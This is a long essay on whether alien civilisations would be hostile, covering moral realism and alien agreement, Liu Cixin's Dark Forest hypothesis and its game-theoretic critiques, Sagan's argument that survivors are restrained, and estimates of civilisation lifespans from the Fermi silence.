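Agreement is strong evidence against accident. It makes tracking more probable, but only because accident becomes less probable, and the probability of shared selection pressures rises in the same proportion. Shared selection pressures were twice as probable as tracking before contact, and they remain so whether contact reveals agreement or disagreement. Neither result would give a realist and a follower of Street anything new to argue about if both had ruled out accident from the start.

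Evidence can separate the two explanations when selection has pushed the species in different directions. Suppose we ask intelligent hive-bees whether it is wrong to kill one's brothers. The chance that they agree with us is still 80 per cent if both species track a moral truth, but it might be only 10 per cent if selection shaped both views. We can leave it at 20 per cent if the views arose by accident. If the bees agreed with us, the probability of tracking would rise from 20 to 57 per cent, and that of selection would fall from 40 to 14. If they disagreed, the probability of tracking would fall to about 6 per cent. Sidgwick's superior bee would therefore be much better evidence for moral truth than a galaxy of social primates who returned favours.

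Mulgan suggests that we might find evidence of this kind without meeting aliens. If life turned out to be common, one possible explanation for why we see no sign of other civilisations would be his idea that every lasting civilisation comes to value leaving the galaxy alone. Selection would not easily explain such agreement, since it tends to favour creatures that spread, so Mulgan concludes that discovering common life would make objective values more probable. He accepts that the support is weak, because civilisations might instead be unable to spread.

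Realism can also be true despite disagreement, because one species may have found the truth and the other missed it. The disagreement would still lower our confidence. Suppose we think we have a 90 per cent chance of being right about a yes-or-no moral question, and that the aliens are equally reliable and reached their answer independently. If they disagree with us, each side has a 50 per cent chance of being right. If we thought the aliens were right only 60 per cent of the time, our confidence would fall to about 86 per cent.

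How much we could learn from them then depends on how reliable we think their moral judgement is. Their success in physics might be some evidence of reliability, but skill in physics may not carry over to ethics. If we judged them less reliable because they killed their brothers, we would be assuming our own answer to the question in dispute. They could use the same reasoning to judge us less reliable for letting our brothers live.

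## The Dark Forest: is competition a universal rule?

Intelligent bees who felt no duty to humans would not necessarily attack them. But many people expect aliens to attack because they think all civilisations have to compete with each other, whatever their ethics. The best-known argument for this view comes from *The Dark Forest* (2008), a science fiction novel by the Chinese writer Liu Cixin.

### Liu Cixin's argument

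In the novel, a sociologist named Luo Ji works out how civilisations must treat one another. He starts from two axioms, that survival is a civilisation's primary need and that civilisations keep expanding while the total matter in the universe stays the same. He combines these with two other ideas, the chain of suspicion and the technological explosion.

Suppose we find a civilisation near another star. It may be peaceful, but we can't be sure, and it can't be sure about us. Even if each side believes the other is peaceful, neither can be sure the other trusts it, and a side that feels distrusted has a new reason to fear the other. This is called the chain of suspicion. Two groups of humans can often end it by talking. Civilisations light-years apart with nothing in common would find that much harder, and a hostile one could send the same friendly messages as a peaceful one.

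Even a neighbour too weak to hurt us now might be unsafe to ignore, because technology can develop very quickly on the scale of the universe. Ours took only about three hundred years. A neighbour that looks primitive today could be ahead of us by the time our next message reaches it, and learning that we exist might set off its growth.

Luo Ji concludes that civilisations should hide, and should destroy any other civilisation they find before it can destroy them. Liu compares civilisations to armed hunters in a dark forest. A hunter who comes across any other life can only "open fire and eliminate them". Luo Ji tests the theory by broadcasting the position of a distant star, which an unknown civilisation then destroys. He saves Earth from an invasion by threatening to broadcast the position of the invaders' planet.

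The argument assumes almost nothing about alien values. The hunter shoots whether he has found a demon, an angel or an infant, and doesn't need to hate any of them. By this reasoning, even pacifists would shoot if they put their own survival first. The hunters' motives would also be easy to understand, because a frightened human might do the same. So anyone who expects a Dark Forest can't also expect alien motives to be beyond our understanding.

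*The Dark Forest hypothesis is absurd* (Smith, 2024) points out that earlier science fiction writers, such as David Brin, had imagined civilisations hiding from a few killers. Liu's novel makes the much stronger claim that any sensible civilisation would become one of the killers. According to *Is the universe really a 'dark forest' full of hostile aliens in hiding?* (Milligan, 2024), Liu calls this "the worst of all possible universes" and presents it only as a possibility, not as a description of our own.

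### Evolved competitors and rational agents

People who think competition is universal usually rely on natural selection or on a claim about rationality. The argument from selection is that creatures that seize and hold resources tend to leave more descendants, so any intelligent species will have had competitive ancestors. Even if this is right, it applies only to rivalry within and between species on one planet. To extend it to civilisations, one would have to show that they also compete in ways that favour the aggressive ones.

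The claim about rationality doesn't depend on ancestry. Lane (2025), in *The extraterrestrial hypothesis*, argues that we can know nothing of an alien civilisation's ultimate goals, but that it will want to preserve itself and acquire resources because it needs both to achieve any other goal. Lane takes this idea from writers on artificial intelligence, including Nick Bostrom and Steve Omohundro. The argument would apply even to Mulgan's contemplative civilisations, which would need to survive and power their telescopes to go on contemplating the cosmos.

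This is a better basis for a universal claim than natural selection, but a rational agent acquires resources only when they are worth the effort. Lane thinks fetching matter or goods from another star would take an advanced civilisation more effort than producing them at home. If so, Liu's axiom about finite matter gives such a civilisation little reason to attack anyone, at least until it has used up its own surroundings.

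Lane thinks the most valuable resource would be information, such as another planet's biology, art and technology. An advanced civilisation might therefore watch us in secret, and put off destroying us as long as the value of what it learned outweighed the danger we posed. Lane uses this to argue that scientists should take seriously the possibility that aliens are already active on Earth. The same two goals could therefore lead a civilisation either to destroy others or to observe them secretly.

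An agent's ultimate goals may also rule out some means of survival. In an earlier paper, *Self-Preservation and Information*, Lane sets ultimate goals aside because they would be unlikely to affect us unless they expressly involved less advanced civilisations. But this exception covers the universalist civilisations discussed earlier, which value certain things wherever they occur. A civilisation that valued our lives would still want to survive, but killing us would destroy something it cared about.

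Lane replies that the interstellar environment is unlikely to reward an external ethics that puts anything before survival. That may be true, but it is a claim about which civilisations last, not about what rationality requires, so the argument from rationality here depends on the argument from selection.

### The Hobbesian trap

Fear can cause an attack even when neither side wants anything the other has. The table shows an illustrative case, in which higher numbers are better and our result is listed first.

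| | They refrain | They attack |
|---|---|---|
| We refrain | 4, 4 | 0, 3 |
| We attack | 3, 0 | 2, 2 |

Peace is the best outcome for both civilisations. One that attacks a peaceful neighbour gets 3 instead of 4, so neither has a reason to attack out of greed. But if we refrain and they attack, we get 0.

Let *p* be the probability that they refrain. If we refrain, we can expect 4*p*. If we attack, we can expect 3*p* + 2(1 − *p*), or 2 + *p*. Refraining is better when

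4*p* > 2 + *p*,

which means that *p* has to be more than two thirds. If we are 60 per cent sure that they are peaceful, we should attack them, and if they are 60 per cent sure of us, they should attack too.

The game has two equilibria: both sides refrain, or both attack. In each, neither side could do better by changing only its own choice. Attacking is *risk-dominant*, which means it is the better choice for a side that thinks the other is equally likely to refrain or attack. When *p* is one half, refraining is worth 2 and attacking is worth 2.5. Game theorists call this kind of game a stag hunt, after hunters who can catch a stag together but may each settle for a hare.

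The result depends on the numbers. If mutual peace were worth 10 instead of 4, we would need to be only 22 per cent sure of them. The philosopher Steven Firth makes a similar point without numbers, according to Koberlein (2023), in *Place Your Bets*. Firth thinks the trap arises because both sides are averse to risk, and that they should think more about what they could gain. He also thinks we would already know a good deal about any aliens who contacted us, because they would have evolved in the same physical universe and could not have developed technology without cooperating.

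Lane would reply that this cooperation need not extend to us, and that an advanced civilisation could collect whatever it wanted to know without our help. Firth's argument would then apply better to us, who have much to learn, than to them. *SETI From the Perspective of Intercivilizational Politics* argues that it is probably impossible to predict what would be rational for aliens without knowing their appetite for risk, which is a problem for both Lane and Firth. A civilisation may also contain many institutions that want different things, and so have no single appetite for risk.

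Jebari and Olsson-Yaouzis start from a game between the United States and the Soviet Union in which war is risk-dominant. The Cold War did not end in nuclear war, but the two governments could talk, sign treaties and watch each other's conduct for decades. Jebari and Olsson-Yaouzis think we could not communicate with aliens, so they argue that first contact would lack this protection and that fear might lead both sides to attack. They add that it might be premature to conclude that we should strike first.

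They do conclude that the location of an alien civilisation would be dangerous knowledge, because anyone who had it could easily send a message. That conclusion is hard to reconcile with the International Academy of Astronautics' declaration, which asks discoverers to report a confirmed detection to the public in full.

### How far suspicion spreads

In the novel, suspicion seems to grow until attack is the only option. *Dark Forest Theory* (Ou, 2026) uses computer-checked proofs to show that Liu's two axioms do not imply this. Civilisations could put survival first, compete for finite matter and still live in peace if they could verify one another's intentions, if a stronger power punished attackers, if defence were much easier than attack, or if they dealt with each other often enough. Ou then adds assumptions that exclude these cases and asks what follows.

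In Ou's model, a strike succeeds with probability *q*, and the other side strikes with probability *r*. If we wait, we die when they strike and succeed, which has probability *rq*. If we strike first, we die only when our strike fails and theirs then succeeds, which has probability (1 − *q*)*q*. Ignoring the cost of a strike, attacking is therefore safer when

*r* > 1 − *q*.

If nine strikes in ten succeed, believing there is a 10 per cent chance that the other civilisation will attack is enough to justify striking first. If only three in ten succeed, we should wait unless we are more than 70 per cent sure that it will attack.

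Suspicion spreads only if a little fear is enough to make some peaceful civilisations strike. Suppose one civilisation in five attacks whatever others do, and half of all strikes succeed. If the peaceful civilisations are all alike, none of them will strike until it thinks its chance of being attacked is at least 50 per cent. The actual chance is 20 per cent, so they all wait, and because each can work out that the others will wait, the chance stays at 20 per cent.

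Suppose peaceful civilisations strike at different levels of danger, spread evenly from zero to certainty. A 20 per cent danger makes a fifth of them strike, which raises the danger to 36 per cent. That makes more of them strike, so the danger rises to 49 per cent, then 59 per cent, and eventually approaches certainty. Liu's chain of suspicion behaves like this, but his axioms don't establish that civilisations' thresholds vary in this way.

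Attack can still be risk-dominant when suspicion does not spread. Ou finds that if one civilisation in five is hostile, attack becomes risk-dominant once strikes succeed more than 40 per cent of the time. If the two sides also observe the chance of success slightly inaccurately, which is realistic, they attack when it is above that level and wait when it is below. This partly supports Liu, because an advanced civilisation's weapons might succeed nearly every time. But war then depends on military technology, so it is not a universal rule.

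### One neighbour or many

These games have only two players. Jebari and Asker (2024), in *Saved by the Dark Forest*, argue that finding one civilisation nearby would change the game, because it would suggest that many others exist. If the Galaxy had only a thousand civilisations, a neighbour fifty light-years away would be very unlikely. If civilisations are common, and we and our neighbour have both survived among them, something may be stopping them from attacking. If both sides reasoned like this, each could become confident enough in the other to avoid the trap, which in the game above means *p* rising past two thirds.

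Jebari and Asker's argument is general because it does not depend on knowing what the mechanism is, but this also leaves open whether the mechanism would protect us. If the other civilisations had survived by hiding, we could not count on the same protection. Our neighbour might also have become visible only recently. If its radio signals began eighty years before we heard them, they would show only that nobody had destroyed it within eighty years.

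Having many civilisations can also be dangerous in itself. Navarro and Pereau (2026), in *Game Theory Narratives of the Three-Body Trilogy*, analyse a game in which many civilisations would benefit if a planet they have discovered were destroyed, but each would prefer another to attack it. Let *v* be the benefit to each civilisation and *c* the value of what an attacker gives up to attack. As the number of civilisations grows, each becomes less likely to attack, but the chance that at least one does approaches 1 − *c*/*v*. If an attacker gives up a tenth of what it gains, that chance approaches 90 per cent.

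This result assumes that everyone wants the planet destroyed, whereas Jebari and Asker infer from the survivors that civilisations generally don't attack. We therefore can't learn much from the number of neighbours unless we also know something about what they want.

### Neighbours nobody has seen

An attacking civilisation also has to consider others that might see the attack. Janne Korhonen argued in 2013 that an attacker needs several things to go right at once. For example, the strike must hit and destroy its target, and no undetected civilisation must respond. Korhonen multiplies four such probabilities, so an attacker that is 95 per cent certain of each still has about a 19 per cent chance of being punished.

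*First Attack, Final Offensive* (Dam, 2026) formulates the problem of unseen neighbours as a theorem. Dam examined sixteen treatments of when to strike first, nine about civilisations and seven from the study of human conflict. Ten assume that all the players are known. The other six include unobserved parties only in simulations, informal arguments, or games where strikes and replies arrive instantly. Dam chose these works because they seemed relevant, so the count does not describe the whole literature.

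No civilisation can be certain that it has found all its neighbours. Dam asks how much this uncertainty matters to a civilisation that wants only to survive for as long as possible. This civilisation has found another one nearby and can strike it, collaborate with it or do neither. Civilisations it has not observed may attack it, help it or destroy the neighbour it has found, and what they do may depend on what the first civilisation does.

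Striking looks most attractive against a known aggressor, a neighbour that will certainly attack at every later step. Dam gives an example in which a civilisation has a 90 per cent chance of getting through each step if nobody attacks it. The aggressor's attacks succeed 99 per cent of the time and the civilisation's own strikes 90 per cent of the time. Nobody attacks the civilisation in the first step. We can add up its chances of being alive at the start of each of three steps:

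- If it strikes, the chances are 1, 0.9 and 0.73, for a total of 2.63.
- If it does nothing, the chances are 1, 0.9 and 0.008, for a total of 1.91.

With nobody else around, striking is therefore worth about 0.72 extra steps. But suppose that strangers destroy the aggressor at once. Suppose too that they attack the civilisation if it has struck and protect it if it has not. It can now expect almost 2.8 steps if it does nothing and only about 1.9 if it strikes, so striking costs it 0.9 steps. If *w* is the probability of this unlucky case and nobody else acts otherwise, striking is better when

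0.722(1 − *w*) > 0.9*w*,

or when *w* is below 0.445. Dam proves that no other behaviour by strangers could make striking cost more than this. A civilisation that gives at most a 44.5 per cent chance to any stranger acting should therefore strike, whatever else it believes about strangers. Above that threshold, the answer depends on what it thinks they would do.

Let *m* be the number of extra steps a course is worth when no stranger acts, *a* the chance of getting through an ordinary step, and *n* the number of steps after the first. Dam's general threshold is

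*m* / (*m* + *a*(*n* − 1)).

The threshold for striking the aggressor is always below one half, because *m* is smaller than *a*(*n* − 1). Over two hundred later steps, it falls to 0.039. A civilisation with a 10 per cent chance of dying at each step cannot expect to last long, so striking gains it only about 7.3 steps. Strangers who protected it could keep it alive for up to 179 more steps.

This fall in the threshold depends on very powerful helpers. If strangers never help, the threshold for striking the aggressor is 0.471 over two later steps and 0.474 over two hundred. The fall also depends on strangers being close enough to respond quickly. Over six later steps, the threshold is 0.398 if a reply could arrive at the next step, but 0.768 if none could arrive before the fifth. A civilisation might reasonably think it had no neighbours that close, although it could never be certain.

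Dam's result does not show that striking is a mistake. Striking may still be the best choice for a civilisation that expects strangers to act, if it has reason to think they would not punish it. The theorem also limits the case for collaborating or doing nothing. It does not apply to a civilisation that knows every option but one would destroy it.

Strangers can even make it safer to strike. Suppose a strong enemy has already found us, and striking our neighbour would reveal us to a weak enemy that would attack before the strong one did. The weak enemy would probably fail, but the strong one has only one weapon, and the small chance that we had already been destroyed could be enough to make it strike elsewhere. In Dam's example, striking our neighbour raises our expected survival from 1.97 to 4.87 steps out of seven.

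Liu's argument fails as a general rule because it bases what a hunter should do only on the hunter and the life he has just found. If the forest might contain other hunters, he also has to judge how likely they are to act and what they would do, neither of which follows from the axioms.

### What a small scruple changes

The civilisations' motives also matter. In *Higher-Order Reasoning under Intent Uncertainty Reinforces the Hobbesian Trap*, Kuusela and Roy (2024) simulated two civilisations whose technology improved at different speeds. At each turn, one of them could hide, attack or do nothing. An attack by the stronger side always destroyed the weaker one, which then had to start again.

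Kuusela and Roy varied how much the civilisations disliked attacking. When attacks brought even a small reward, they made up about half of all actions, mainly because the stronger side attacked nearly every time it had a turn. Even a small penalty for attacking made attacks rare. They interpret this penalty as mostly moral, since they assume that weapons would take little of an advanced civilisation's resources.

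They then gave the stronger civilisation reason to fear that the weaker one would overtake it. If attacking carried no penalty, the stronger side always attacked. In another version, both sides regarded attacking as a tenth as bad as their own destruction. If the stronger side knew this and treated its rival as rational, it never attacked. But if it thought there was an even chance that its rival had no such scruples, and was nearly sure that its rival would overtake it, it attacked in up to 23 per cent of runs. The margin of error is almost 25 percentage points, so the results suggest that such attacks can happen, but give little indication of how often.

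The simulation therefore supports only part of Liu's argument. Decent civilisations may attack out of fear, but a small moral reluctance to attack, known to both sides, prevents most attacks. Values look irrelevant in the novel because Liu assumes that civilisations cannot know each other's values. Kuusela and Roy also leave out several things that might deter an attacker by assuming that each civilisation knows where the other is, weapons arrive instantly and nobody else can intervene.

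### Natural selection among civilisations

Someone could accept all this and still expect only hunters to remain after a few billion years, because hunters would destroy the civilisations that were too trusting.

Milligan objects that there is no evidence for such a process. Darwin had evidence about competition between living things, but we have none about competition within or between alien civilisations, or even about how such a civilisation would behave. Milligan also doubts the forest metaphor. Real forests are noisy, and their inhabitants evolve together and depend on one another, as flowers depend on birds for pollination.

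The first objection is a good reply to anyone who claims to know that hunters have won. It does not affect the Hobbesian trap, which can arise between two frightened civilisations without any history of selection. The point about real forests is weaker, because birds and flowers depend on each other as close neighbours, and civilisations separated by light-years might have nothing to exchange.

Even if selection operates, it may not favour hunters. Ou also considers a population in which more successful strategies spread. As before, one civilisation in five is hostile and half of all strikes succeed. Striking takes over among the other civilisations only if more than 37.5 per cent of them strike at the start. Below that level, it dies out among them. Dam also discusses recent simulations by Kwan Hong Tan, in which a Dark Forest likewise develops only under some conditions.

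Competition could also be deadly without fear or malice. *"First in, last out" solution to the Fermi Paradox* (2018) suggests that the first life to achieve interstellar travel might wipe out all its competitors simply by expanding. It would probably not notice them, just as a construction crew may not notice an anthill it destroys. This argument requires only one such civilisation, and even careful individuals might send out less careful self-copying probes.

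If that has already happened elsewhere in our Galaxy, the expansion has not reached Earth, and it may never reach everyone. *Exploring Fermi's Paradox using an Intragalactic Colonization Model* (2024) describes simulations in which even enormous civilisations left large gaps between their colonies, where small civilisations survived. The other paper on the Fermi paradox proposes instead that nobody else has got this far, in which case the careless builders would most likely be our own descendants.

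### Can anyone hide?

Liu's Dark Forest depends on civilisations being hard to see, but Smith argues that space offers little cover. Apart from a little dust, little blocks the view between two planets. By Smith's rough calculation, seeing details one centimetre across from ten light-years away would take a set of linked telescopes as wide as Saturn's orbit. Large structures and powerful machines would be much easier to see, and an advanced civilisation could also send probes. If it wanted to destroy all its rivals, it could inspect every star instead of waiting for someone to broadcast.

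Smith's view fits current practice in astronomy. Vidal, Fields and colleagues (2026), in *The Search for Technosignatures*, review many possible signs of technology that do not depend on a wish to communicate, including changes to a planet's atmosphere and structures around its star. They also calculate that a civilisation travelling at a tenth of the speed of light could have crossed the Galaxy 4,500 times since Earth formed.

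Smith also asks who would carry out the exterminations if everyone were hiding. Lane can answer that one silent hunter within range is enough to make the forest dangerous, even for civilisations that have never thought of hiding or attacking. The hunter could attack and stay hidden, since its victims might never learn where the attack came from.

But Lane agrees that the theory has trouble explaining why we are still here. Ancient hunters could have sent probes to find planets with life and destroy them long before anyone there built a radio. Many planets are billions of years older than Earth, and we have never hidden. Lane concludes that no ancient civilisation has fully followed the Dark Forest strategy, and suggests that any watchers are keeping us alive for the information. A simpler explanation is that there are no hunters within reach, and Lane's claims about rational agents don't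 make this less likely.

The advice to stay silent is easier to defend than the advice to strike. Ou finds that hiding is better than broadcasting when

(increase in the chance of detection) × (increase in danger after detection) × (loss from extinction)

is greater than the benefits of broadcasting plus the cost of hiding. Extinction is such a great loss that even a small increase in risk can make hiding worthwhile. This does not require most civilisations to be hostile or most strikes to succeed. But if others would find us anyway, broadcasting does not increase the chance of detection, and we gain nothing by hiding.

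Complete silence also seems unlikely. The astronomer Seth Shostak told National Geographic that people have "never given the slightest thought to turning off all the radars". Oxygen has been present in Earth's air for more than two billion years, and distant astronomers could take it as a sign of life. Silence would therefore protect us mainly from hunters who had missed this sign, or who ignored living planets until they detected radio signals.

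## Sagan's survivors: does avoiding self-destruction select for restraint?

Carl Sagan argued that a civilisation that could not control its aggression would destroy itself soon after it developed the weapons to do so. He thought most hunters would die out this way before they could threaten anyone else, and that any civilisation that lasted long enough to meet us should therefore be peaceful.

### One premise, two uses

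In *The Quest for Extraterrestrial Intelligence* (1979), Sagan guessed that about a million civilisations in our Galaxy were capable of radio astronomy. If a long and thorough search found none of them, he thought the most likely explanation would be that societies destroy themselves before they can build powerful transmitters. He returned to the idea in the last episode of his television series *Cosmos* (1980), where he wondered whether civilisations like ours "rush inevitably, headlong, to self-destruction" (transcript: *Who Speaks for Earth?*, organism.earth).

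The hopeful use of the premise concerns the civilisations that survive. Sagan and the Soviet astrophysicist Iosif Shklovskii described two extreme possibilities, which Darling quotes in *hazards to extraterrestrial civilizations*. A civilisation might destroy itself within about a century of becoming able to communicate between the stars, or it might learn to live with itself and then last for hundreds of millions of years. Sagan writes in *Pale Blue Dot* (1994), quoted by Stafforini in *fermi paradox*, that the survivors "place limits on what may and what must not be done". In a line that Quotewise lists under Sagan's name, an alien in his novel *Contact* (1985) says that aggressive civilisations "destroy themselves, almost always". The alien adds that its own people would leave such a civilisation alone and make sure nobody else bothered it.

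Sagan thought even an undecoded message would be valuable, because it would prove that someone had survived what he called technological adolescence. He also hoped the senders might include instructions for surviving it.

Self-destruction explains why we haven't detected other civilisations only if it happens to nearly all of them. It selects for peaceful visitors only if some civilisations survive and aggression destroyed the others. If most civilisations died in laboratory accidents, the survivors would be careful, but they might still conquer others.

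A contributor to the online magazine Cato Unbound is suspicious of this line of thought. The contributor argues that people who assumed life and intelligence were common had to explain why we hadn't detected other civilisations, and that short lifespans for those civilisations were a convenient explanation. On this account, Sagan was really warning humanity about nuclear war. He may well have been, but the selection argument could still be sound.

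### Comrades from other stars

Soviet writers often reached Sagan's conclusion through different reasoning. According to *Is the universe really a 'dark forest' full of hostile aliens*, much Soviet-era writing about space assumed that advanced civilisations must have progressed beyond conflict and would treat us as comrades.

Ivan Yefremov wrote "The Heart of the Serpent" (1958) as a reply to an American story, Murray Leinster's "First Contact" (1945). In Leinster's story, a human and an alien crew meet in deep space and get on well, but neither dares to go home in case the other follows and attacks. Yefremov's cosmonauts discuss the story and find its fears primitive. They believe that no society could organise flights between the stars until it had ended war and exploitation at home.

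Yefremov's argument from progress requires history to move in the same direction on every planet. Sagan argues from selection instead, so most civilisations could learn nothing, since those would not survive to meet us.

The Soviet space programme was awkward for Yefremov's argument, because its engineers had designed the rocket that launched Sputnik in 1957 to carry a hydrogen bomb. His defenders could reply that a flight to another star is so much harder that only a united planet could manage it, but a planet could unite without being kind.

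The psychologist Steven Pinker argues for moral progress without relying on Marx, claiming that humans have become less violent over time. Turchin, who studies history with mathematical models, asks whether we should therefore expect advanced aliens to be even more peaceful. Even if Pinker is right, the trend comes from one species and mostly concerns how humans treat one another.

### The arithmetic of survival

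Suppose that equal numbers of restrained and unrestrained civilisations acquire dangerous technology at the same time. A restrained one has a 0.001 per cent chance of destroying itself in any year, compared with 0.1 per cent for an unrestrained one. If *h* is the yearly risk, the share of each group that survives *t* years is (1 − *h*)ᵗ.

| Years | Restrained civilisations left | Unrestrained civilisations left |
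|---|---|---|
| 100 | 99.9% | 90% |
| 1,000 | 99% | 37% |
| 10,000 | 90% | 0.005% |

If the two kinds start in equal numbers, restrained civilisations outnumber the others by about 20,000 to one after 10,000 years, without any civilisation having to become more restrained. Even if there were a thousand unrestrained civilisations for every restrained one at the start, the restrained would be ahead by about 20 to one.

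In reality, new civilisations would presumably keep appearing. With these risks, a restrained civilisation lasts 100,000 years on average and an unrestrained one 1,000. If both kinds arise equally often, the restrained will eventually outnumber the unrestrained by 100 to one. But if unrestrained civilisations arise a hundred times as often, they will make up half of those in existence, and most of the unrestrained ones will be young.

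Sagan could reply that we are unlikely to hear from young civilisations. A society slightly behind ours has no radio telescopes, so a message would probably come from one far ahead of us. This helps his argument, but a civilisation could be far ahead of us and still be only a thousand years old.

The table also assumes that the danger never passes. In the hopeful scenario Sagan described with Shklovskii, it passes after about a century. But with a yearly risk of 0.1 per cent, 90 per cent of unrestrained civilisations would survive that century. The yearly risk would have to be about 9.5 per cent to eliminate as many of them in a century as the table shows being eliminated in 10,000 years. Sagan's argument therefore works only if the danger is extreme for a short period or lasts for thousands of years.

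### Other ways to survive

The calculation would give the same result if we replaced "restrained" with any other word for civilisations with a low risk of self-destruction. Selection of this kind favours whatever lowers that risk, and restraint is only one candidate.

An unrestrained civilisation could also survive longer by spreading out. Suppose it lives on two planets, and each planet's population has a 0.1 per cent chance of destroying itself in any year. If one does, people from the other planet take a century to resettle the empty one. One of the two populations will die out about every 500 years, but the other has only about a 10 per cent chance of dying out before the resettlement is complete. The civilisation would last about 6,000 years on average instead of 1,000, and longer still with more planets, though its members would be no less quarrelsome. They would also be more likely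 to reach us than a civilisation that had stayed at home.

A tyranny might survive by watching everyone who could build a dangerous weapon. Or one state might destroy all its rivals, and its descendants could live in peace for a million years and remember that last war as the beginning of civilisation. Because they survived by destroying rivals, they might do the same to a newly discovered neighbour, even without the fear that makes first strikes tempting in a Dark Forest.

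Deterrence is the most familiar possibility, because many people credit it with preventing a nuclear war between the United States and the Soviet Union. If each side holds back only because the other can retaliate, neither is showing restraint in the sense used here, since neither could gain by attacking. A civilisation that survived this way would have learned not to attack anyone who could hit back, but we probably couldn't hit back.

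Even a civilisation whose members show real restraint towards one another may not extend it to outsiders. It has to control how its members treat one another to avoid destroying itself, but how they treat strangers makes no difference unless the strangers are a threat. The great powers of Europe fought no wars against one another between 1871 and 1914, but in the same years European states conquered most of Africa. Gilster and Cooper (2020), in *SETI and Altruism*, add that kin selection would not extend to us unless life had somehow spread between the stars.

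Sagan might answer that a society that had really overcome its aggression would not want to conquer anyone. This is plausible if aggression is a single trait, but in humans it doesn't seem to be, since many soldiers are gentle at home.

### How long do civilisations last?

All of this takes for granted that civilisations do tend to destroy themselves. Rahvar and Rouhani (2026), in *Constraints on the Lifespan of Intelligent Technological Civilizations in the Galaxy*, worked out what the silence implies about their lifetimes. They started with about a million Earth-like habitable planets in the Galaxy and assumed that each produces one technological civilisation during the five billion years or so in which it can support life. If a civilisation lasts *L* years on average, the number in existence at any time is

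1,000,000 × *L* / 5,000,000,000 = *L* / 5,000.

We are one civilisation, so if the average lifetime were more than 5,000 years, we should expect others. Rahvar and Rouhani stress that this figure is an upper limit under optimistic assumptions, not a prediction. If only one habitable planet in a hundred produced a civilisation, the limit would rise to 500,000 years. Varying only the number of habitable planets across their plausible range, from 100,000 to ten million, would lower the limit from 50,000 years to 500.

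They also calculated that two civilisations would have to last at least about 100,000 years to find each other by signals or travel. Lifetimes between 5,000 and 100,000 years would therefore also be consistent with the silence.

A short average lifetime would not rule out Sagan's survivors. If 99 of every 100 civilisations lasted 1,000 years and the other lasted 400,000, the average would be just under 5,000 years, but about four in five of the civilisations existing at any time would be long-lived. The calculation uses only lifetimes, so it cannot show what ended the short-lived civilisations or what kept the others going.

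### Collapse and recovery

A civilisation may also collapse and recover, perhaps many times. *Projections of Earth's Technosphere* (Blanco, Haqq-Misra and Profitiliotis, 2026) simulates ten possible futures for humanity over a thousand years. In each, a society develops technology and uses up resources, and it collapses if the resources run out or a random disaster strikes. After a collapse, it lies dormant for some decades, then starts again with part of its original resources.

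Seven of the ten futures collapsed in all 200 runs. A society called "Living with the Land" was the worst affected and was technologically active only 38 per cent of the time. It began with 600 units of resources and used 2.5 a year, so it ran out after about 240 years. After a century of dormancy it recovered a tenth of its stock, which lasted 24 years, and the cycle repeated.

These results depend heavily on numbers the researchers chose, which they say do not come from observation. "Living with the Land" is supposed to be a low-impact society, yet it depletes its resources the fastest of the ten futures. The two futures that never collapsed could not have done so, because they used up no resources and faced no disasters. An authoritarian future called "Big Brother is Watching" collapsed about ten times, but it began with scarce resources and a fairly high risk of disaster, so the simulation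 is not evidence that tyrannies fail to last.

The work by Blanco and colleagues is more useful for showing that Sagan's choice between destruction and survival leaves out recovery after a collapse. In most of the futures that collapsed, the rate of depletion and the share of resources recovered afterwards mattered most. Blanco and colleagues suggest that stores such as the Svalbard seed vault in Arctic Norway could help a society rebuild. A violent society with good stores might then outlast a gentle one without them, because it could recover from more collapses.

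Repeated collapse could also explain the silence. If two civilisations are each active 38 per cent of the time, independently of each other, both will be active at once only about 14 per cent of the time.

### An end without violence

Civilisations might also die out because their members stop having enough children. Dougan (2026), in *Observations concerning the extinction of humanity and exocivilizations*, notes that the average number of births per woman worldwide fell from 5.3 in 1963 to 2.2 in 2023, just above the 2.1 or so a population needs to replace itself. Dougan expects the figure to settle at about 1.35, which would leave roughly 10,000 people by 3000. If it settled at 0.6, the population would fall to that size by 2434.

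Dougan thinks aliens might follow the same course. Any species that builds a civilisation will probably have few predators, reduce infant mortality and invent contraception. Its members may then prefer doing other things to raising children. Dougan admits that this generalises from humans, but says the idea that aliens destroy themselves with nuclear weapons does too.

That is a fair reply to Sagan, but the forecast is doubtful because some groups have more children than others. Suppose that 1 per cent of people belong to a group that averages three children per woman, the rest average 1.35, and children grow up to have families the same size as their parents'. After six generations, this group would make up about half the population, and the population would be growing again. But many children do not follow their parents in family size, so the recovery might come later or not at all.

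If depopulation does end most civilisations, the survivors will be those whose members kept wanting children. There is no obvious reason for them to be peaceful, and they might need more room.

### What the silence cannot tell us

In *Revisiting the Fermi Paradox*, Spahn and Teufl (2026) question whether the lack of alien signals needs a special explanation. They modelled planets that pass from no life to primitive life, intelligent life and then a "Space Age", with a chance of falling back at each stage. They estimated the chance that a signal from within 500 light-years would have reached us during the roughly 65 years in which we could have detected one. If planets typically take about as long as Earth did to reach the last stage, the median chance is at most 3.4 per cent.

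We should therefore expect silence if Earth is typical. Spahn and Teufl tried 100,000 random combinations of assumptions and found that slow evolution, frequent extinction and short Space Ages could all produce it. The combinations that produced silence did not form distinct groups, and some included Space Ages that lasted 10,000 years on average.

Aliens may also exist but have little interest in exploring. *A Less Terrifying Universe?* (Corbet, 2025) proposes that technology reaches a limit not far beyond ours. The Galaxy might hold about 100,000 civilisations, a figure Corbet calls somewhat arbitrary. They would send out a few probes, find neighbours at much the same level, and lose interest. In that case, self-destruction need not have removed any civilisations, and our neighbours could be as aggressive as ever.

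We would expect to hear nothing if civilisations were rare, uninterested or prone to destroying themselves, so the silence is little evidence for any one of these explanations over the others. Dougan takes the silence to suggest that machines will never become conscious, because conscious machines would have outlived their makers and colonised the Galaxy by now. This argument works only if someone out there has built machines.

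We are the only technological civilisation we know of, and our own survival is weak evidence about the risk of self-destruction too. If our yearly risk had been 1 per cent since 1945, we would still have had a 44 per cent chance of reaching 2026. At 0.1 per cent the chance would have been 92 per cent, and at 0.001 per cent it would have been 99.9 per cent. We also could not have observed our own failure. Spahn and Teufl similarly point out that the evolution of intelligent life on Earth does not show how probable it was.

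One old alien civilisation would be better evidence, since it would prove, as Sagan said, that survival is possible. But it might have survived by luck. If a million unrestrained civilisations had started 10,000 years ago, each with a 0.1 per cent risk of destroying itself every year, about 45 would still exist. To show that restraint helps civilisations survive, we would need to compare several that lasted with several that did not.

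### Expansion as a human habit

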